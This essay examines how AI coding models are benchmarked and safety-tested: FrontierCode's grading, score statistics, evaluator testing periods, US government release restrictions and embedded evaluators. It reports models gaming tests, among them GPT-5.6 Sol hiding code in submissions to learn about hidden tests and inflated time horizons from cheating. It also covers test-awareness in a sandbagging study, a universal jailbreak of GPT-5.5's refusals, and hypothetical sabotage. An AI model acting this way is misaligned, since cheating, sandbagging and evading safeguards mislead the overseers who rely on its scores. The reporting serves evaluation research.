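One task asks the model to add a function called `LOG_WARNING` to a C++ project and use it for every warning. The function prints to the standard error stream, the channel programs use for error messages. Claude Opus 4.8 failed the task because, when a warning ran over several lines, it consistently used the function for the first line only and sent the rest straight to the error stream. A user would see the same text, but if a maintainer later changed `LOG_WARNING` to write to a file, the first line would go to the file and the rest would still appear on the screen.

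The maintainer of each project divides the requirements into *blockers*, which would stop a merge, and other items, such as readability, which would not. Each item has a weight. The scoring rule is roughly

score = 0 if the solution fails any blocker; otherwise, the weight of the items it passes ÷ the weight of all items

A solution that passes every blocker but misses style items worth 10% of the weight would score 90%. The graders use six methods, most of which don't depend on a model's rating.

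| What the grader checks | How it checks |
|---|---|
| The code does what the task requires | Runs hidden tests |
| Nothing else has broken, and the code meets the project's formatting rules | Runs the project's own commands |
| The model's own tests are meaningful | Runs them on the old code, where they must fail |
| An unusual solution to a complex task works | A model adapts names and other details in the tests or the code, then the tests run normally |
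| The change stays within its task | Limits the files and number of lines it may touch, sometimes with a model's help |
| The code is well designed and readable | A model reviews it against written instructions |

A model could write a test that always passes, which would look like careful work but prove nothing. To catch this, the grader runs the model's own tests on the old, faulty code and rejects any that pass.

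Each task's author has to test the rubric before Cognition accepts the task. For what Cognition calls a "hack report", the author plays a lazy or dishonest programmer and tries to get a passing score with a wrong or incomplete solution. The author then writes a correct but unusual solution to see whether the rubric unfairly rejects it, and Devin looks for further loopholes. The author also writes four solutions of different quality to check that their scores spread between 0 and 100%. An experienced contributor and a Cognition researcher review the result, and researchers solve a random selection of the tasks themselves.

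Cognition keeps the tasks private so that developers can't train on them. But the underlying projects are public, so an agent with internet access could look up the original fix. Since version 1.1, a run scores zero if it is flagged for consulting a source that contains the solution, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

Lu and colleagues describe FrontierCode's grading accuracy in two incompatible ways. In one place they say it has an 81% lower rate of false positives, meaning bad solutions that pass, than SWE-bench Pro. In another they say it makes 81% fewer errors of both kinds than other leading benchmarks. The difference matters because making a grader stricter can reduce false positives while also causing it to reject more good code.

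For the first scores, Cognition ran each model five times on every task at each available level of reasoning effort, averaged the five runs, and reported the best level. Opus 4.8 scored 13.4% on Diamond, GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.7%. On the easier Main and Extended sets, Opus 4.8 scored 34.3% and 51.8%. Kimi K2.6, the best model with downloadable weights, scored 3.8% on Diamond, 16% on Main, and 37% on Extended. GPT-5.5 used as little as a quarter of the tokens that Opus 4.8 did, so a customer who paid by the token might still have preferred it.

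When Cognition (2026) added Claude Sonnet 5 to Devin on 30 June, it announced that the model scored 53.8% on Extended and passed 57.6% of the time. Failed solutions score zero, so the passing ones must have averaged about 93% (53.8/57.6). Sonnet 5 therefore lost nearly all its points on blockers rather than on finer judgements of style.

This makes the choice of blockers crucial, and that choice is a matter of judgement. METR's maintainers approved only about two thirds of human changes that their projects had already accepted, so another maintainer might well have merged the `LOG_WARNING` solution and asked for a tidier version later. A rubric applies the same standards to every model, but those standards are fixed and come from one project. A fault that Opus 4.8 could probably have corrected after a single comment counts the same as code that doesn't work. FrontierCode measures how often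 a maintainer could accept a model's first attempt. Programmers who work with a model step by step also care how it responds to correction, which is one reason a model with high scores can still get poor reviews.

### Version 2.0

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0*, published on 27 October 2026, has larger and more varied tasks than version 1.1, taken from 55% more projects. The tasks now include patching security flaws and making programs faster. The reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines on average, and the tasks have 43% more blockers.

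Many of the new requirements cover what Cognition calls thoroughness, which means doing things a careful programmer would do even if the prompt doesn't mention them. For example, if the prompt reports a bug in one part of the program and the same bug exists in a neighbouring part, the model should fix both. Cognition contrasts this with a task from Terminal-Bench 4.0, another coding benchmark, which asks for a faster version of part of a graph library. That prompt lists what the model may leave out, describes the hidden checks, and gives the exact speed the program must reach. The task is a good test of problem-solving, but few customers write such complete instructions.

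Cognition also audited its reference solutions more closely. The reference now differs from the change the project originally accepted in 80% of the tasks, up from 60% in the first version. This should make memorising the original change less useful to a model. During one audit, an agent found a security hole in a project's accepted code, which Cognition reported to the maintainers.

The scores at the October launch, each at the model's best reasoning effort, were as follows.

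| Model | FrontierCode 2.0 score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% |
| SWE-2 (Cognition's own model) | 23.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% |

Two weeks later Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 49.1% for Fable 5.2, the best in its comparison. These figures are not comparable with the June figures because the tasks and blockers are different.

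### Cognition's interests

Cognition has more roles than most benchmark makers. It also sells Devin, trains its own models and tries some of its rivals' models before release. Its head of research, Silas Alberti, co-created FrontierCode, and OpenAI quoted him at the launch of GPT-6 Astra. In July 2026 Anthropic published an interview in which he called Claude Fable 5 the first model he would trust to run overnight. Cognition therefore grades companies that it depends on for early access and that compete with some of its products.

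Cognition has also used the benchmark to promote its own model. *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) says in its second sentence that SWE-2 scored 50.0% on FrontierCode 1.1 Main, within one point of Claude Fable 5.1, while costing 64% less. The same post reports that SWE-2 trailed Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 4, scoring 27.3% to Fable 5.1's 55.8%.

One possible explanation is that Cognition's researchers know what FrontierCode rewards and could teach a model those habits, such as keeping changes small, even if they never train on its tasks. But SWE-2 also beat Fable 5.1 on another benchmark, DeepSWE 1.1, by 73.0% to 67.4%, so its strength was not limited to Cognition's own tasks. Cognition then released FrontierCode 2.0 with its own model in sixth place out of eight, at little more than half the score of Opus 5.5. A company rigging its benchmark to favour its own product would be unlikely to publish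 that result. The evidence so far doesn't suggest that Cognition has manipulated the scores, though they would be easier to trust if someone with no coding product ran the tests.

### Where launch-day scores come from

A developer can run a public benchmark itself before launch, choosing the harness and settings, and publish the result in its announcement. For a private benchmark, it needs the cooperation of whoever holds the tasks, so Lu and colleagues opened FrontierCode's evaluation to all model makers. Without such an arrangement, a benchmark firm can wait until the model is public and then test it as quickly as possible.

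For short tests, evaluators can easily wait until a model launches. Kryukov and Petrov (2026), writing on the website of the web framework Ruby on Rails, published results for Claude Fable 5.1 the day after its launch. They ran it 63 times, typically for 5.4 minutes, so the whole test would have taken about six hours even with one run at a time. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes a far slower benchmark of 34 tasks, such as rewriting the version-control program Git in another language. Each model attempts every task five times, and each run can last up to 20 hours. Even if all 170 runs started together, the test could take most of a day, so a score on such a benchmark in a launch announcement probably means that someone tested the model before launch.

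Several firms sell that service. LLM Stats invites developers to connect an unreleased model and runs "the same benchmarks the public leaderboard uses, before launch". Vals AI, which tests models on coding, finance and legal work, sells to businesses and model developers under negotiated contracts and publishes no price list, according to Sacra's market research profile *Vals AI*. a16z's *Investing in Vals* says Vals can produce results within hours of getting access to a model. It adds that Vals keeps some test sets private and limits the number of runs, which makes it harder for a developer to tune a model to the test. a16z has invested in Vals, so it has a reason to describe the service favourably.

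Vals AI criticises benchmarks that model developers produce or run, because the developers can pick favourable examples and settings. The complaint is fair, but a firm that sells to developers also has a reason to please them. Artificial Analysis's independence policy bars developers from paying for results or for changes to its methods. The ban on paying for changes is important because even a small one, such as a longer time limit, can help one model more than another.

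Even if developers are banned from buying results, they might still be allowed to keep bad private results secret. If so, the public will see too many good scores at launch, much as Arena's private ratings let developers reveal only the variants they chose to release. Artificial Analysis aims to test leading models within a day of release, so a released model's bad result may not stay secret for long. But those tests come after the launch announcement, and nobody will repeat the private test on a version that never ships.

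Readers also need to know who ran a test, because two websites may report the same measurement. Epoch AI runs some benchmarks itself, with the same settings for every model, and takes other results from official leaderboards or original sources. Its FrontierCode scores come from Cognition's leaderboard, so they are not independent confirmation of Cognition's results. Epoch records which harness each model used. For FrontierCode 1.1, these included Claude Code, Codex, mini-SWE-agent and Devin, so some scores reflect different harnesses as well as different models.

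### How large a lead has to be

A benchmark is a sample of the work a model might do, and a different sample would give a slightly different score. If a model's true success rate is p and the benchmark has n tasks, the standard error of its score is

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a score of 50% on 100 tasks, the standard error is √(0.25/100) = 0.05, or 5 points. The error in the difference between two models is larger because luck affects both scores. If the runs are independent, it is √(5² + 5²), or about 7 points. Two equally good models would differ by 5 points or more about half the time, so a 5-point lead is weak evidence that one model is better. To meet the usual scientific standard, the lead would have to be about 14 points, a gap at least that large being expected by chance only one time in twenty.

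Many of the differences that developers advertise are much smaller. On the 100 tasks of FrontierCode 1.1 Main, Cognition's September table gave GPT-6 Astra 53.3%, Fable 5.1 50.9%, SWE-2 50.0%, Grok 4.6 48.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 47.5%. By the simple formula, these five models are indistinguishable. (FrontierCode gives partial credit, but passing solutions score so highly that the formula is still a good approximation.)

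The formula assumes that each model is run once and on different tasks, but a careful evaluator can run each model several times and give them all the same tasks. Averaging repeated runs reduces the random variation in results on each task. Suppose a model always solves 40 of the 100 tasks, never solves another 40, and has an even chance on the remaining 20. Only those 20 can change its score from one run to the next. The standard error from this variation is √(20 × 0.25), or about 2.2 points, for one run and 1 point for the average of five.

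The second improvement is to compare the models task by task. Tasks that both models solve, or that both fail, don't help to decide which is better, so only the tasks where they differ count. If A alone solves b tasks and B alone solves c, A leads by b − c tasks, and the standard error of that lead is

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) tasks

If A solves 55 of 100 tasks and B solves 50, with 10 that only A solves and 5 that only B solves, the standard error of A's lead is √(15 − 0.25), or about 3.8 tasks, instead of 7. Even so, two equally good models would split those 15 tasks at least this unevenly about 30% of the time. In the best case for A, where it solves five tasks that B missed and B solves none that A missed, the chance of so uneven a split is still about 6%. A 5-point lead from one run each on 100 tasks therefore can't meet the one-in-twenty standard.

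Five runs of each model and a paired comparison can together meet it. If both models behave like the one in the example, with the same 20 uncertain tasks, the standard error of the difference between their five-run averages is only about 1.4 points. A 5-point lead would then be strong evidence that A is better on these 100 tasks. A buyer who wants to conclude that A is also better on other code has to allow for luck in the choice of tasks, which repeated runs don't reduce. In the same example, when a single model's score is used to estimate its success on similar tasks, five runs lower the standard error only from 5 points to 4.6, and adding tasks would lower it much more.

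Cognition's practice of running every model five times on the same tasks is therefore better than the simple formula suggests, although its June charts had no error bars. Reporting only the best effort level adds a small bias, as choosing the best of several variants does on Arena. With five equally good levels and a run-to-run error of 1 point, the bias would be about 1 point. FrontierSWE's leaderboard reports the best and worst of each model's five trials, which gives readers some idea of the variation. Outsiders would need results for each task to make a paired comparison, and Cognition could publish these by task number without revealing the tasks.

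Kryukov and Petrov's Rails results let buyers compare three models on cost and speed, although their accuracy was nearly identical. Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 each succeeded in 58 of 63 runs and Fable 5 in 57, but a difference of one run isn't meaningful in a test of this size. The full set of runs cost $75 with Fable 5.1, $120 with Opus 5 and $146 with Fable 5. Fable 5.1 was also the fastest.

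## Safety evaluators' short test periods and the government reviews of 2026

Safety evaluators test what a coding model could do for an attacker or without supervision, while benchmark makers test whether its work is good enough to use. Safety evaluators have often had only about a week for their tests. In June 2026 the US government also began to restrict releases, and in one case it took two models off the market.

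### What safety evaluators measure

Safety tests of a coding model mostly examine how long a task it can finish alone, how well it can attack computer systems, how much it could speed up AI research, and whether it is honest about its work. Customers pay for many of these abilities. An agent that can trace a bug through a large codebase can also search that codebase for a security hole.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests a model's cyber ability by having it try to break into simulated networks called cyber ranges. The results depend heavily on how much text the model may process. According to OpenAI's May 2026 playbook, performance improved by up to 59% when AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens. It was still improving at the highest limit, so the test may have underestimated the model's full ability.

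AISI also tests safeguards. Its experts found a "universal jailbreak" for GPT-5.5, a single attack pattern that bypassed the model's refusals on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. They used Codex to build a harness that repeated the attack at each step. A tester who only typed requests by hand might have judged the safeguards much stronger.

To test skill at AI research, evaluators set tasks from the daily work of an AI laboratory. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) gave it a task called Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, which involves training a small language model as fast as possible. METR also interviewed an Anthropic researcher and used the company's answers to a questionnaire. It called the model "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", meaning tasks whose answers someone can check. METR was uncertain whether the model could fully automate AI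 research and development, but thought this unlikely.

Models' weak results on tasks that depend on judgement help explain the caution. In November 2026 METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Researchers have to decide which experiments are worth running, so a model's coding scores may overstate how much of a researcher's job it could take over.

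Honesty is the hardest of these to test. Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in models, tested whether GPT-5.5 would sandbag, or deliberately do badly, after being led to believe that high scores might cause OpenAI to remove an ability or block the launch. GPT-5.5 still answered correctly. But in 52% of these samples its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognised an alignment test, compared with 0% in a control condition. This makes the good behaviour hard to interpret, because a model that suspects a test may behave differently in ordinary use.

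### METR's time horizon

METR estimates a model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, by giving it a large set of tasks that people have also done. METR measures each task's difficulty by the time it took a person, not the time the model spends working, as eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out. If a model finished a 40-hour task in two hours, METR would still count it as a 40-hour task.

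METR's original method fits an S-shaped curve to the successes and failures. One way to write it is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and k is how sharply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If h is 40 hours and k is 1, the model should complete 80% of 10-hour tasks, 50% of 40-hour tasks and 20% of 160-hour tasks. A manager who wants an 80% success rate would therefore give the model tasks of about 10 hours, a quarter of its time horizon.

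In its update of 20 November 2026, METR found that GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays this result from The Information, along with a doubling time of about 3.6 months for the best models.

The full title of the update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". One reason is the time it takes to find out how long people need for the tasks. Having one expert attempt each of 50 forty-hour tasks would take 2,000 hours, about a year's work for one person. The new task set includes tasks much longer than the old ones, and for the longer ones METR relies on estimates of the human time.

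The choice of tasks also affects the result. When METR (2026) revised its task set and test software in January, its estimates shifted even though the models had not changed. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 by 11%, while the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, so progress looked faster.

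Cheating has become an even larger source of error. In METR's usual harness, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested. METR (2026) counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. METR thinks the wording of a harness's instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

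Evaluators need time to find such cases. GPT-5.4 at first appeared to have a time horizon of about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours after people reviewed its successes and removed those achieved by cheating. An evaluator who had to report before that review would have overstated the model's time horizon by a factor of about two. A rushed test can also understate a model's ability, as happened on AISI's cyber ranges, where a small token budget made models look weaker than they were.

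### How long the tests last

Developers don't always disclose how long outside evaluators had to test a model. The test periods up to April 2026 in the table come from miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which quotes system cards and METR's reports. An AI model compiled that list, and miclchen spot-checked it. The last column converts each period into approximate working days.

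| Model | Evaluator | Documented period | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | 5 |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days, with an earlier checkpoint | 5 |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 3 weeks | 15 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks | 15 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days | 6 |
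| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI (US government) | A one-week window | 5 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days, with two checkpoints | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, mid-2026 | METR | Length unclear; summary dated 26 June | Unclear |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | METR | Length unclear; observations dated 23 September | Unclear |

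OpenAI's system card gives 15 days for o3, while METR gives three weeks, but the two figures match if OpenAI counted working days. A week of access to a model allows less than a week of testing, because evaluators have to connect their software and write up the results.

Test periods have not become steadily shorter. OpenAI gave METR two or three weeks for its main models after GPT-4.5 in 2025, while the documented tests of Anthropic's models lasted eight days at most. These figures cover only tests whose length was disclosed, so they may not be typical of either company. Some earlier tests were much longer. Red teamers began testing GPT-4o about two and a half months before its launch in May 2024, although the model changed during testing.

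METR wrote down its observations on Mythos 5.2 nearly seven weeks before publishing them in November, which gave Anthropic time to act on them. In a later report, METR called the version it had tested "Model 3 Early", so readers have to judge how well the findings apply to the released model. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, but METR approved the final text.

### Why Apollo gave no assessment of Opus 4.6

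Anthropic gave Apollo a first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second on 26 January, then released the model on 5 February. Apollo has indicated that it had less time for testing than these dates suggest. It gave no formal assessment because it expected the experiments it needed to take "a significant amount of time" to develop.

Testing a model's honesty often requires new experiments. If a model recognises an existing test, as GPT-5.5 often seemed to, the evaluator has to build a more realistic one, check that the model treats it as real, and read the reasoning from many runs. It was better for Apollo to publish no conclusion than to run its old tests and report finding nothing, because readers might have mistaken that for evidence that the model was safe.

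To its credit, Anthropic reported Apollo's decision in the system card. But it did not delay the launch to give Apollo more time, and released the model on 5 February without Apollo's assessment. In the same weeks, Anthropic's customers could judge Opus 4.6 on their own projects in a few days because they already had suitable work and knew what a good result looked like.

### The European standard and the three access levels

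The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. It recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days for most kinds of serious risk and most testing methods. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of research organisations, similarly says in its AEF-1 standard that evaluators often need at least 20 business days to assess a substantially new system.

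By that measure, AISI had 15% of the recommended time for Opus 4.6. GPT-5 came closest to the recommendation. METR received its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. METR's first access came 20 working days before launch, though it is unclear whether it could use the model throughout.

A short period in the table does not prove that a company broke the Code. The tests of o1-preview, GPT-4.5 and o3 took place before the Code existed, and the word "most" allows exceptions. The Code also calls for "appropriate" access without specifying exactly what that includes.

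Charnock and colleagues tried to fill this gap in January 2026 with three access levels, each combining access to the model, information about it, and time to test it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Requests and responses, the raw reasoning, several checkpoints, a version without trained refusals, and a way to switch off the filters | System instructions, topics left out of training, and the safeguards in use | At least 20 business days | A minor update or a low-risk model |
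| AL2 | Adds further training on the evaluator's data and the probabilities of each next word | Adds the settings and the methods behind the developer's own tests | At least 20 business days | A large jump in ability |
| AL3 | Adds a full view of the model's internals | Adds full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days | A model whose release depends on the results |

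Charnock and colleagues match these levels to three standards that the Code calls "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. When they wrote, no outside evaluator had tried AL3's deepest access on a closed model, and no developer appeared to have given outsiders more than 20 business days. They thought AL2 was already feasible for frontier companies, because existing security measures could manage most of its risks.

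The time requirement makes even AL1 demanding. METR had several of AL1's forms of access to GPT-5.6 Sol. Such extensive access is less useful if the evaluator has no time to use it.

Deeper access can partly make up for a short test. Suppose a model sabotages one coding task in a thousand. An evaluator who can only send requests needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the sabotage at least once, because 0.999^3000 is about 0.05. If the sabotage consists of one known command, an evaluator who can see the probability of each next word could estimate the rate of sabotage from far fewer runs. This doesn't help find kinds of sabotage nobody has thought of, which takes time as well as access.

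### The developers' case for short periods

Developers have practical reasons to keep tests short. Staff must answer evaluators' questions and supervise their access, and the model may change during a long test. A long test may also delay the launch. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 73 days after Opus 4.5, so four weeks of outside testing would have taken up 38% of that time. Charnock and colleagues accept that one to three weeks can reveal obvious weaknesses and give some assurance that a model has not passed a danger threshold.

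This is a good argument for a short test of a minor update. If an evaluator tested the previous version thoroughly, it can rerun the same tests and compare the results, and another 20 business days may add little. The argument is weaker for a model with new abilities, because the old tests may be too easy or the model may recognise them. Evaluators can also avoid some of the delay by preparing their harness on an earlier checkpoint while customers are still trying the model, then spending the final days on the version that will ship.

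OpenAI's May 2026 recommendations focus more on the quality of tests than on their length. OpenAI recommends that evaluators state in each report what kind of claim they are testing, because different claims require different methods. To find the most a model can do, evaluators should use the best harness and a generous budget. To compare two models, they should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same. To test safeguards, they should use the strongest attack within a realistic opponent's means.

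OpenAI also wants evaluators to check samples from every test for problems that could distort the score. The model may have cheated, refused to try, seen the answers in training, or deliberately done badly, and some tasks may be impossible to solve. If a model can make repeated attempts, the report should consider the expected cost of each success. For example, if an attack works in only 5% of attempts and each attempt costs $200, a criminal could still get one success for about $4,000 on average.

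These recommendations are sound, and to OpenAI's credit, several would make its own models look more dangerous, because a stronger harness and a larger budget generally raise the measured ability. But these changes also make a test slower. If one run takes 20 hours, as on the longest benchmarks, an evaluator with three days can run a set of tasks, look at what went wrong and repeat the set once. OpenAI's list of what a report should disclose covers tokens, retries, cost and running time, but not the number of days the evaluator had access to the model, which would help readers judge whether the other checks were possible.

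### The American interventions of June 2026

CAISI's role in testing Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 was much like any other evaluator's. It had about a week with each model, and Anthropic decided when to release them. In June 2026 the US government became more involved in release decisions.

An executive order that month called for a "voluntary framework" to give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. It disclaimed any licensing requirement, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Thirty days is about 21 working days, so the longest access period under the order is close to the European minimum. A developer could stay within the order's limit by giving the government only three days, which is far below that minimum.

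On 12 June the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. It used export controls, which limit the technology that American companies may supply to foreigners. The models returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, Lawfare reported. When officials made that request, they had already shown that they could take a model off the market.

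More is publicly known about these decisions than about any tests behind them. METR published its summary of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, but its time-horizon test could not have settled whether to restrict the model, because the result depended so heavily on how METR counted cheating. METR also cannot limit a release. The request to limit this one came from the government, which has its own testers and sources of information.

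The withdrawal of the two Anthropic models is, on its own, weak evidence that a government test found something alarming. A test may have done so, and CAISI's place in the Commerce Department makes that easier to suspect, but officials can also use export controls because they worry about who might obtain a technology, without a new test of what it can do. The models' return is just as hard to interpret. Anthropic may have improved the safeguards, or officials may have received assurances about who would use the models.

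Even with a clear test result, officials would still have to decide who can use a model. If a model broke into a simulated company network in three out of ten attempts, for example, officials could keep it from everyone, or let security teams use it first to find and repair the same weaknesses in real networks. The test measures how often the attack works, but the choice also depends on how quickly companies can make repairs and whether attackers will soon have a similar model from elsewhere.

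Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice. That fairly describes the pressure on developers, since a company that turns down a voluntary request now knows what might happen. But applicants for an ordinary license know what they have to show, whereas The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information on its testing framework. Without published criteria, a developer can't know which result would keep its model off the market, and outsiders can't check whether officials treat companies alike.

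### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 the developers proposed letting outside evaluators work inside their companies as a different remedy for short tests. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised "ongoing, employee-like access" for a team that would check safety practices, report incidents and examine models during training. He compared these evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks.

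On 18 September Anthropic announced that Accenture would be one of its evaluators. Faculty, an AI company that Accenture bought in January, would lead the work, which includes attacking the models to find weaknesses and testing their safeguards. Anthropic is paying Accenture, as Stanciuc also reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), but the $1 billion that Constantin reported may not all be the fee. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least that much in building capacity.

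A month later Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access as well, and said METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. METR's test of Mythos 5.2 had relied on sending requests to the model and on what Anthropic chose to tell it. A separate METR assessment, published in early November, used much more internal information to examine how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Newsroom America, it suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of progress there, but the published version was heavily redacted.

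On 12 September, OpenAI's Sam Altman said that independent evaluators would get desks, badges and laptops, and the right to publish their findings. In its official plan ten days later, OpenAI named no partner and set no terms of access. It said only that evaluators might come into its offices for the most sensitive work.

The November pilot agreements supplied many of the missing terms. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). They will examine whether training encouraged models to work secretly against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. Four months is more than four times the European minimum, and Apollo will have access to training records that it could not get from a few days of requests. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of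 training that rewards a model for good results.

The agreements also limit what evaluators can say. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

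Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter arrangement, which lasts six weeks from early December. Transluce's staff will review OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour, and can use at least one internal OpenAI model. OpenAI must approve the staff and can refuse requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce may not publish results about models that remain internal. The full report goes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

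Transluce says this access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but concludes that they don't meet Altman's promise, and the published terms support his conclusion. The terms still let outsiders see much more than they usually can in a pre-launch test. The duty to report refused requests is particularly useful, because readers will know which questions the evaluators could not investigate.

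### Who should pay

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold shares in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's money, but as a major customer of Anthropic, it has a commercial relationship to protect. Constantin contrasts this with Europe's system of product checks, in which the assessors have no commercial stake in what they assess.

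METR and Transluce avoid part of this problem by refusing payment, although OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. Gyges also objects to METR's nonfinancial ties, quoting its disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a building that hosts some of them. An accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

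Others object to where evaluators get their money. Many groups grew with funding from effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations to where they do the most good and has long worried about AI. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that critics have attacked some evaluators for these links. The AI Evaluator Forum has called on companies to use "meaningfully independent" evaluators, but *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) questions whether the forum's twelve members qualify. For example, one METR board member was a founding adviser to Transluce, and the head of another evaluation group, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics.

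These ties don't show that any particular finding is wrong. Few people know how to test frontier models, and many of them learned by working at the companies or with each other. Donors who fear AI may make an evaluator too quick to report danger, which is the opposite of the bias that dependence on a developer would tend to create. Publishing methods and transcripts would let others check for both biases, but the confidentiality terms restrict this.

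The pooled funding that Anthropic says it would prefer could remove some of the financial pressure. Every developer might pay a fixed share into a fund, and an independent board would choose the evaluators. An evaluator would then not lose its next contract over a harsh report. But each developer would still control access to its models and records, and could turn away an evaluator it disliked unless a law required that access.

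## Early reviewers and the launches of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

Reviewers with early access also have ties to the developers. The chief executive of Every, one such reviewer, has talked openly about its ties. In Every's reviews, called Vibe Checks, staff with different specialties each give their own verdict on a new model. Every had published more than 24 of them by early 2026. Since a review has to be ready for the launch, the developer's timetable largely determines how long the staff have to test the model.

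Separate verdicts are useful because a model can suit one job and not another. In August 2025 Every called GPT-5 a significant upgrade for everyday users but "a step backward" for advanced work with coding agents, while some developers from OpenAI's preview were praising its programming. In February 2026 Every judged Claude Opus 4.6 the strongest coding model it had tested, after it solved difficult iPhone programming tasks that rival models had failed, but also found it slow, occasionally overconfident and less consistent than GPT-5.3-Codex. A programmer who reads each change might reasonably choose Opus, while one who leaves an agent running overnight might prefer GPT-5.3-Codex.

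One of Every's long-running projects could serve as a more exact test. Dan Shipper, the chief executive, told Platformer that he had been trying since GPT-3 to get a model to copy-edit like Every's editor in chief, Kate Lee, and that it had only just begun to work. Every collected 30,000 of Lee's past edits, wrote a prompt from them, and improved the prompt by trying it on old documents. Every could give a new model the same documents and count how many of Lee's edits it reproduced. The count would be harder to dispute than an impression, though it would favour whichever model Every had tuned the prompt for and penalise good edits that Lee did not make.

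### Reviewing companies one depends on

Every's review of Claude Sonnet 5 concluded that "a model pitched for everyone impresses no one". Shipper admitted that the labs would probably prefer Every not to publish such criticism. He has friends at OpenAI and Anthropic, and he described his aim as helping to make better AI "in partnership with them". A reviewer who thinks of the companies as partners may be tempted to keep the harshest criticism private, though Every did publish this review.

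Shipper compared the labs to oven makers, who can build an oven without knowing how to make a soufflé. He said that Every works out what the models are good for, and the labs respond by improving them for that use. This is a stronger claim of influence than most testers make, but like Anthropic's customers, he named no specific fault that a company had fixed. He added that the labs sometimes decide to make such products themselves. Every sells an email assistant, a file organiser, a writing tool and a dictation app, and a lab could release any of these as a feature of its own product. In June Every published an essay about this risk.

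So Every depends on the labs for early access and for the models its products run on, but it also competes with them. Its main protection is that readers pay for its opinion, so a reputation for flattery would hurt it. It reported $3 million in total revenue as of February 2026. Shipper thinks better models can't take away its position as an arbiter, because "no one trusts a model company to tell you where they objectively sit".

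Relying on paying readers creates a different bias, towards treating each release as important. When Every reviewed GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its newsletter invited readers to a session for paying subscribers only, held the next day, on working with that model and Claude Fable 5.1. Every would have less to teach if a new model changed nothing. But this bias favours new models in general, so it should affect comparisons between two new models less than it inflates excitement about both.

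### Early reviews of GPT-6 Astra

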